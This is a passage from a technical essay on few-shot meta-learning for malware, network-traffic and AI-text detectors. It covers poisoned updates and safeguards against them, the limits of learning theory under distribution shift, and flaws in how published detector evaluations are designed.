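Checking the labels would stop the random wrong labels in Korycki and Krawczyk's first experiment, but not the poisoned support images or the harmless programs with a hidden pattern, because those were already labeled correctly. The source of each example therefore matters as much as its label. If an attacker controls 1% of all inputs, a random support set of ten has about a 10% chance of containing any of the attacker's examples. But if the detector picks the ten most unusual inputs, the attacker may be able to supply all of them. Random selection is therefore safer, and it also worked better for the device classifiers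 of Azizi and colleagues.

Update limits have some direct experimental support. Capping the influence of extreme examples improved Korycki and Krawczyk's monitor on every stream, even without its other protection. A similar safeguard could be to compute a prototype as the median of the support examples instead of the mean. For the harmless files at 1, 2 and 6, the median is 2, so the attacker's program doesn't affect the dividing line. After a real change to 4, 5 and 6, the median moves to 5, as it should. The median stops being a safeguard once the attacker controls two of the three files.

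Limiting the size of each update slows adaptation to real drift and does not stop a patient attacker. Suppose the dividing line may move by at most 0.5 at a time. If a real change requires it to move from 4.5 to 6, the detector needs three updates and makes avoidable errors in the meantime. An attacker can move the line just as far in three steps. REACT's penalty on large corrections also restrains each adaptation, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who poisons the data.

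An operator can also test an updated detector before using it and keep the old one if the new one is worse. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) studied this check on three collections of network traffic. The check helped when the new detector was at a disadvantage, such as having much less training data than the old one. When the two had comparable data and preparation, the check brought no benefit on average. In 13 replays of real traffic in its original order, always installing the new detector caused no net harm.

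Checking a detector before installation may be more useful than these averages suggest when it has been adapted on only ten examples. But none of the reported comparisons involved an attacker. The test examples must come from a source the attacker can't influence, or the attacker could poison both the update and the check. Even a clean test set would probably miss an attack that relies on a hidden pattern, because the poisoned detector behaves normally on files without that pattern.

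Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is easy for many meta-trained detectors because they keep their starting weights. It limits the damage once somebody discovers a poisoned update, but it also restores the older version's errors on drifted inputs. None of these studies tested rollback under attack, so the case for it rests more on its ease than on evidence.

A frozen reference model, which never learns from new data, can't be poisoned after deployment. Minato and colleagues' results suggest that such a model could keep a monitor's evidence from disappearing as the main detector adapts. Leong's results show that disagreement between two classifiers can expose some attacks. Nobody has tested a frozen model against the poisoned updates described here. It would become less accurate as the data drift, and an attacker could study it for as long as it stayed in use. When it disagrees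 with the updated detector, the cause may be poisoning or successful adaptation, and someone has to label some of the disputed inputs to find out which.

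## Why unseen distributions limit adaptation

The argument for meta-learning assumes that past and future tasks come from the same distribution, and that a few labelled examples are enough to identify a new task. A task might be a month, a customer, a generator or an attack method. If both assumptions hold, a detector that learned to adapt to many past tasks will probably adapt well to the next one.

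### What the theory guarantees

Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, gave the argument a mathematical form. Each task is a probability distribution $P$ over inputs and labels, and an environment is a distribution $Q$ over tasks. The learner has to choose a hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$, which is a limited set of candidate classifiers. For a detector, this could be every classifier that a particular set of features allows. A good choice contains an accurate classifier for nearly every task, so Baxter scores $\mathcal{H}$ by the error of its best classifier, averaged over tasks:

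$$\text{er}_Q(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}_{P\sim Q}\Big[\inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \text{er}_P(h)\Big]$$

The learner doesn't know $Q$, but it can compute the same average, $\widehat{\text{er}}(\mathcal{H})$, on $n$ past tasks with $m$ examples each. Baxter proved that if $n$ and $m$ are large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{er}_Q(\mathcal{H}) \le \widehat{\text{er}}(\mathcal{H}) + \varepsilon$$

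for every hypothesis space under consideration. In plain terms, features that suit enough past tasks will also suit new tasks from the same environment. Learning related tasks together can also reduce the number of examples needed from each. In an earlier experiment that Baxter describes, a distance measure learned from 400 Japanese characters worked for learning 2,600 others.

The guarantee bounds only the average error across tasks, so if that average is 2%, as many as a tenth of tasks could still have an error of 20% or more. It also ensures only that $\mathcal{H}$ contains a good classifier, and ten examples may not be enough to find it. Baxter's separate bound for learning a new task requires at least $16/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which is 1,600 for a margin of $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

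### Whether the past contains enough tasks

A security firm with 24 months of files, each month treated as one task, has far too few tasks for this theorem. The theorem requires at least $64/\varepsilon^2$ tasks, or 6,400 for a margin of 0.1, and a second condition raises the number further. With 24 tasks, the margin would have to exceed 1.6, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The months are also not independent draws, since most malware families active in May are still active in June.

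These numbers are sufficient for every possible environment, including very awkward ones, but real environments may need far fewer tasks. *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* (Setlur, Li and Smith, 2021) provides some evidence from simulated shoppers that 50 tasks can be enough to learn something useful. Each task was to learn one shopper's taste in shoes from five liked and five disliked pairs, and the test shoppers came from the same distribution as the training shoppers. When the number of training shoppers was reduced from 1,000 to 50, a prototypical network's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 77.7%, and first-order MAML's fell from 80.1% to 69.9%. Each shopper contributed one support set and one query set, so the smaller experiments also had less data in total.

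### When future tasks differ from past ones

In the original two-task example, task A had $(c,a) = (1,0)$ and task B had $(4,10)$, where $a$ is the best weight and $c$ sets how steeply the loss rises. Suppose an unseen task has $(c,a) = (1,30)$. One step still removes a fifth of the distance to the best weight, so the MAML start at 2 ends 22.4 away, with a loss of 250.9. The jointly trained start at 8 ends 17.6 away, with a loss of 154.9.

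| Training | Start | Total loss on A and B after one step | Loss on (1, 30) | Loss on (1, −30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 8 | 20.8 | 154.9 | 462.1 |
| First-order MAML | 5 | 10 | 200 | 392 |
| MAML | 2 | 6.4 | 250.9 | 327.7 |

MAML isn't generally worse on unseen tasks, since it beats joint training in the last column. Joint training did better at 30 only because B's steep loss happened to pull its starting point toward 30. MAML is trained to adapt well to tasks from the training distribution, and which method does better outside that distribution is a matter of luck.

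With more steps, both starts come within 1 of the best weight for the unseen task at 30, the MAML start after 15 steps and the joint start after 14. With only ten real files, though, that many steps might cause overfitting. A step size that suited every training task can also make adaptation harmful on a new one. If the unseen task has $c=12$, each step multiplies the distance to the best weight by $1-0.2\times 12 = -1.4$, so the weight overshoots and ends up farther away than before.

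Small differences between past and future tasks do much less damage. If both best weights move by 1, to 1 and 11, the total loss after one step is 6.8 from the MAML start and 16.4 from the joint start, so MAML keeps most of its lead. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for models that learn from examples in the prompt. The extra error on new tasks is limited if the new task distribution is close to the training one in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, but nobody can measure the distance to next year's tasks in advance.

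Experiments also suggest that adaptation depends on how the new data differs from the training data. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) trained small image networks with MAML to judge whether shapes were the same or different. The networks handled a version of the problem left out of training, which much larger pretrained networks had failed to do reliably with ordinary training. The versions used different shapes but depended on the same relation. A detector would be in a similar position if it moved to a new customer whose attackers used familiar methods.

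In *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026), meta-learning matched or beat ordinary deep learning in most conditions, with the clearest advantage when the shift was strong or data were scarce. But models with more training data became "dug-in", adapting efficiently to similar data but needing more examples to learn very different data. Training from scratch remained a strong alternative for very different data. The comparison also used the best accuracy each model reached at any point during fine-tuning, and an operator with ten labelled files can't identify that point.

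### An opponent who chooses the task last

Average loss over a task distribution is a poor guide to performance if an opponent studies the finished detector and then picks the task. Suppose the opponent can set the task's best weight anywhere between −30 and 30, with $c=1$. Against both the MAML start and the joint start, −30 does the most damage and gives the losses in the table's last column. The safest start is 0, where the worst loss is 288. Training for the worst case therefore helps a little, but 288 is still far above the average loss of 3.2 per task that MAML achieved on A and B. If the opponent's range doubled, the worst loss from the safest start would rise to 1,152.

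Baxter's average is also less informative when an attacker can choose the tasks. A detector that fails badly on one task in a hundred may be acceptable if tasks arrive at random, but an attacker who finds that task can use it every day. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of how to test malware detectors, describes adversarial attacks as an artificial worst case of concept drift.

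The best reply to this objection is that real opponents have limits. Their malware must still run, they may not have access to the detector, and many reuse old tools because writing new ones takes time. Rivas and Piplai's simulated attackers, which learned distinct evasion strategies and took turns undermining retraining, are much closer to the worst case than a criminal who sends out the same file for a month. Adversarial querying can prepare a detector for the worst attack within such limits if the defender can specify them.

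### Two worlds with the same inputs

Detectors that adapt without labels must identify the new task from unlabelled inputs, which can be impossible. To prove this, let $R$ be a region of inputs that makes up a share $p$ of the new traffic and is absent from the old labelled data. $R$ might contain the flows of an unfamiliar program that sends large encrypted files at night. In World 1, the program makes backups, and every flow in $R$ is harmless. In World 2, it steals data, and every flow in $R$ is malicious. The two worlds have the same inputs, old examples and labels outside $R$, so a detector without labels from $R$ cannot tell which world it is in.

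Any method of adaptation receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same detector $h$. For each input in $R$, that detector is right in one world and wrong in the other. The two error rates must therefore satisfy

$$\text{err}_1(h) + \text{err}_2(h) \ge p$$

and at least one of them is $p/2$ or more. If $R$ makes up 2% of a million flows, the detector makes at least 10,000 errors in one of the worlds. Flagging flows in $R$ at random doesn't help, because the inequality also holds for the expected error. More unlabelled traffic doesn't help either, since the additional traffic would again be the same in both worlds.

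Backup programs are more common than data thieves, so when traffic could come from either, a backup program is the better guess. Meta-training on earlier programs can teach a detector to guess this way, and it will often be right. But this relies on new programs resembling earlier ones, and a thief who knows that the detector accepts such traffic has a reason to imitate a backup program.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, use a similar construction to test three common assumptions for a learner with old labelled data and new unlabelled data. The first is covariate shift. The second is that old and new inputs have similar distributions, as far as the learner's set of classifiers can distinguish them. The third is that a single classifier in that set works well on both. They prove that covariate shift plus only one of the other assumptions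 is not enough, because for any method there are still cases where its error is at least one half with probability at least one half.

The assumption of covariate shift helps little because it means only that no input changes its correct label, which is no use for an input without an old label. In one of their examples, rescaled here, the old inputs are the odd numbers from 1 to 11, all harmless, and the new inputs are the even numbers from 0 to 10, all malicious. No number occurs in both periods, so no label has changed. With finer spacing, the two sets become almost impossible to distinguish by their general position. The backup example is also consistent with covariate shift in both worlds.

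The other two assumptions are sufficient together. For any classifier $h$ in the set,

$$|\text{err}_{\text{new}}(h) - \text{err}_{\text{old}}(h)| \le \lambda + d$$

where $d$ is the distance between the old and new input distributions, and $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of old and new error that any single classifier can achieve. With an old error of 2%, $\lambda$ of 3% and $d$ of 5%, the new error is at most 10%. An engineer can estimate $d$ from unlabelled inputs. But $\lambda$ depends on the new labels, so without any of them the engineer has to take it on trust.

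### Assumptions that make unlabelled data useful

Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019) note in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* that adaptation without labels requires assumptions, but that strict covariate shift and label shift both permit principled methods.

For covariate shift, the old data must also contain enough labelled examples of every kind of input that now occurs. In the backup example, the old data would already have to include such flows. The detector could then learn from their labels by giving more weight to the old examples that resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show how much this reweighting depends on the covariate shift assumption. In one of their cases, it lowers the error on new inputs from 100% to practically zero. Another case has identical unlabelled data, but the labels of the new inputs are reversed, which makes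 it real drift. There, reweighting raises the error from zero to nearly 100%.

Under label shift, an operator can work out the new base rate from the share of inputs that the detector flags. Suppose the detector still catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless traffic, and it now flags 5.7% of everything. If $r$ is the share of attacks, then

$$0.95r + 0.01(1-r) = 0.057$$

which gives $r = 5\%$. The calculation fails if the attacks themselves have changed, because the detector may no longer catch 95% of them.

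*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) proves that unlabelled examples from the new distribution can replace many labelled ones in certain settings. But even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

Methods for deployed detectors also make assumptions. REACT assumes that attacks are rare and look unusual, and the batch method for AI text assumes that known human writing still represents new human writing. Such an assumption rules out one of the two worlds if it is true, but if it is false, the method can make high-confidence errors, as happened with human writing in unfamiliar genres.

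In this example, one correct label from $R$ is also enough to distinguish the worlds. But if $R$ makes up 2% of traffic, a random sample of ten has only an 18% chance of including any of it, and the operator would need 149 random labels for a 95% chance. Asking an analyst about the unfamiliar program directly is more efficient. However, random labelling worked better for the device classifiers of Azizi and colleagues, so a sensible budget might reserve a few labels for large groups of inputs that the old data don't cover and spend the rest at random.

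### What ten labels leave open

Ten labeled files may be enough to move a prototype, but they are too few to show that the adapted detector is safe to use. Suppose the detector raises no false alarms on ten new harmless files. If its true false-positive rate is $f$, the probability of that result is $(1-f)^{10}$, which is about 5% when $f$ is 26%. The test therefore rules out only rates above about 26% at 95% confidence. The table gives the corresponding limits for other sample sizes.

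| Harmless examples with no false alarm | False-positive rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For small rates, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of examples. The same calculation applies to missed attacks, so a detector that catches ten out of ten attacks in a test could still miss a quarter of attacks overall.

In practice the operator needs a larger sample, because even a good detector raises an occasional false alarm. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of raising none on 300 harmless files. If one false alarm is allowed, the operator needs about 470 files to establish that the rate is at most 1%. These files must be separate from the ones used to adapt the detector or set its threshold. They should also come from many sources, since 300 versions of one installer provide little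 more evidence than one.

Few-shot adaptation therefore reduces the number of labels needed for training, but not for checking. This can still be worthwhile where harmless examples are easy to verify and attacks are scarce. It is less valuable for detectors of AI text, because they lack verified recent human writing.

### Random splits and lucky dates

Published tests often make adaptation look easier than it is. A common reason is that they split the data randomly, which puts future samples in the training set. Malware also comes in families of similar files, and a random split usually puts some members of every family in the training set. Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect of random splitting on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malware. With random splits, the well-known detector DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.91, and another detector, MaMaDroid, had 0.83.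 When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

TESSERACT sets out three rules for a fair test. All training files must predate all test files. Harmless and malicious files must come from the same period, or a classifier can separate them by the version of Android they were written for. The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use. With 90% malware in both training and test data, the time-ordered F1 scores were 0.94 and 0.96, so the decay apparently disappeared. But a detector that flagged every app would score 0.95 on such a test.

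To compare detectors over a whole period, Pendlebury and colleagues use the area under time (AUT), which averages the scores $f_1, \dots, f_N$ from $N$ successive months and gives the first and last half the weight of the others:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{\tfrac12 f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_{N-1} + \tfrac12 f_N}{N-1}$$

Monthly F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an area under time (AUT) of 0.7. A neural network had the highest AUT, 0.64, although DREBIN performed better in the first few months.

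Later studies found similar losses. In *Better Call Graphs* (2025), average accuracy in classifying Android malware fell from 74.9% with random splits to 56.4% with time-ordered ones. But a test that covers a short period can miss the problem. The test files in *EMBER2024* (2025) first appeared 1 to 12 weeks after the newest training file, and the classifiers still detected them accurately.

Even when detectors are trained on older data and tested on newer data, their scores can depend on which years are used. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained Android detectors on one year and tested them on the next. On one dataset, MalScan had AUTs of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.53 on the first three pairs of years and 0.83 on the last, while DREBIN scored between 0.63 and 0.80. MalScan would have beaten DREBIN in a study that used only the last pair, 2017 and 2018, but it scored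 lower on the other three. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over successive windows, which were 0.56 and 0.16 for MalScan and 0.72 and 0.06 for DREBIN.

The apps' dates may be wrong. TESSERACT used the date inside an app's code file, which attackers can change and newer development tools remove by default. Chow and colleagues prefer the date the app appeared in a market, because that is when a detector would have to classify it.

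Detectors can also learn where files came from. When DREBIN was trained on harmless apps from one group of markets and malware from another, its F1 was 0.90 on test files collected the same way but 0.08 when the sources were swapped. A support set drawn from the same convenient sources as the test set could similarly inflate a meta-trained detector's score. Chow and colleagues found that 95% of the Android datasets they surveyed broke at least three of their recommendations.

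### Familiar strangers and instant labels

A test that holds out whole classes can still be easy if those classes resemble the ones in training. miniImageNet, the standard test of few-shot learning, has separate training and test classes, and Setlur and colleagues argue that its test tasks therefore come from a different distribution. *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025) points out that the two sets of classes are closely related, which makes miniImageNet a weak test of adaptation. Both points are correct, because two distributions can be different but still similar.

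Whether training and test distributions match can affect which method looks best. In experiments by Setlur and colleagues, prototypical networks ranked first of four methods on the shoe tasks, where the distributions matched, but third on miniImageNet. The differences were only one or two points, so they justify caution about rankings more than a preference for one method. For detectors, a held-out malware family may share code with a training family, and a held-out jailbreak may be a small variation on a known one. Researchers can make the test harder by holding out all related families or attacks together.

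Many experiments also supply labels as soon as inputs arrive. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) reports that malware labels can take from ten days to more than two years to become reliable, and that antivirus products took about 19 days to detect most of the threats in two collections. Alam and colleagues attribute some of the delay to long queues for sandboxes, the isolated machines that run suspicious files to observe their behavior. If each task is a month and labels take 19 days, the detector can't use its support set until nearly two thirds of the month has passed. A test that adapts the detector on the first day and scores it on the whole month leaves out most of the period when the detector is vulnerable.

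Researchers usually collect labels long after the files appear, when antivirus companies have corrected their early mistakes, and this also inflates test results. To avoid this, *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) requires the training labels, as well as the training files, to predate the test files. The problem probably affects some of the findings in *TESSERACT* too. Labelling 709 apps over two years raised DREBIN's AUT from 0.58 to 0.71, and labelling all 71,988 raised it to 0.82. But the study chose apps old enough for their labels to have settled, which takes about a year. An operator who retrains every month would have to use less reliable labels.

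Monitors that rely on correct labels also work less well when those labels arrive late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier whose precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. With labels a week late, the monitor raised its alarm several steps late, and with labels a month late, it raised none. But the simulation lasted only about 33 days, so a month's delay left almost no time for an alarm. In a longer simulation, the monitor might have detected the loss, but only after a month or more of poor decisions.

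### A high AUROC with few attacks caught

A detector can rank inputs almost perfectly and still miss most attacks at the threshold in use. In *Resilience Against Adversarial Concept Drift in Port Scanning*, Aliaga and Menendez (2026) simulated an attacker who slowed a port scan tenfold and made its traffic volumes resemble those of harmless flows. A random forest then had an AUROC of 0.99 but caught only 2.9% of the attacks at its fixed threshold of 0.5. It raised hardly any false alarms, so nothing would have alerted the operator.

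Aliaga and Menendez use the term "threshold misalignment" for when a detector still scores attacks above harmless flows but its threshold no longer separates them. For example, suppose attacks used to score about 0.9 and harmless flows about 0.1, and disguising the attacks lowers their scores to about 0.3. Every attack still scores above every harmless flow, so the AUROC is 1, but none exceeds the detector's threshold of 0.5, so it misses them. A threshold of 0.2 would catch them all.

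They restored detection by retraining. Retraining the forest on all 2.23 million rows took 357 seconds, while fine-tuning a neural network on 2,000 rows took 2.6 seconds. They conclude that real-time defence requires a model that learns by gradient descent. Their result suggests that lowering the forest's threshold would be a simpler solution. This needs no labelled attacks, because the operator can choose the threshold from recent harmless flows alone, for instance so that it flags 1% of them. A study that reports only AUROC can't show whether a meta-trained detector is better than lowering the threshold.

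A fixed threshold can also start to flag too many harmless files. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a malware detector trained on three months of files kept an AUROC of at least 0.9986 in every later month. But a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. If one file in a thousand is malicious and the detector catches 96% of those, an increase from 0.1% to 0.62% lowers precision from 49% to 13%. Over the same period, families absent from training grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught 70–96% of their files, compared with 97–99% for known families. With monthly retraining, the false-positive rate stayed below 0.2% in every month except one, when it was 0.34%.

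### A test without these faults

A security firm with four years of files could test a meta-trained detector by replaying them in the order they reached customers. It would meta-train on the first 24 months, choose the settings on the next three, and test on the 12 after that. Moving the window forward three months at a time until the data ran out would give four runs. The firm should report the mean, the spread and the worst month. The share of malware should match what customers receive, and harmless and malicious files should come from the same sources.

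At each point in the replay, the detector would get only the labels that existed on that date, including any that later proved wrong. If the first ten verified files of a month arrive on day 19, the detector's errors before that day still count. The firm would fix the threshold before scoring each batch, then report the false-positive rate and the share of attacks caught at that threshold. To check a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the firm would need well over 3,000 harmless files not used in adaptation.

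The comparison should include the same detector without adaptation, the same detector with only a new threshold, an ordinary detector fine-tuned on the same support set, and one retrained on all the labels available by then. All should use the same features and labelling budget. Results for new malware families should be separate from those for known ones, with related families held out together. A customer from a different industry would also be useful for testing a change that the training tasks did not cover.

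Finally, an attacker should get a fixed number of attempts against each adapted detector, using altered files that still run. The firm should report these results separately from those for natural drift and state how much access the attacker had.

The main obstacle to testing adaptation is a lack of suitable data. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), most security benchmarks have no usable time axis, and a single snapshot can't contain drift however researchers split it. Testing also requires a record of when each label arrived and how it later changed, which a firm would have to start keeping years in advance.
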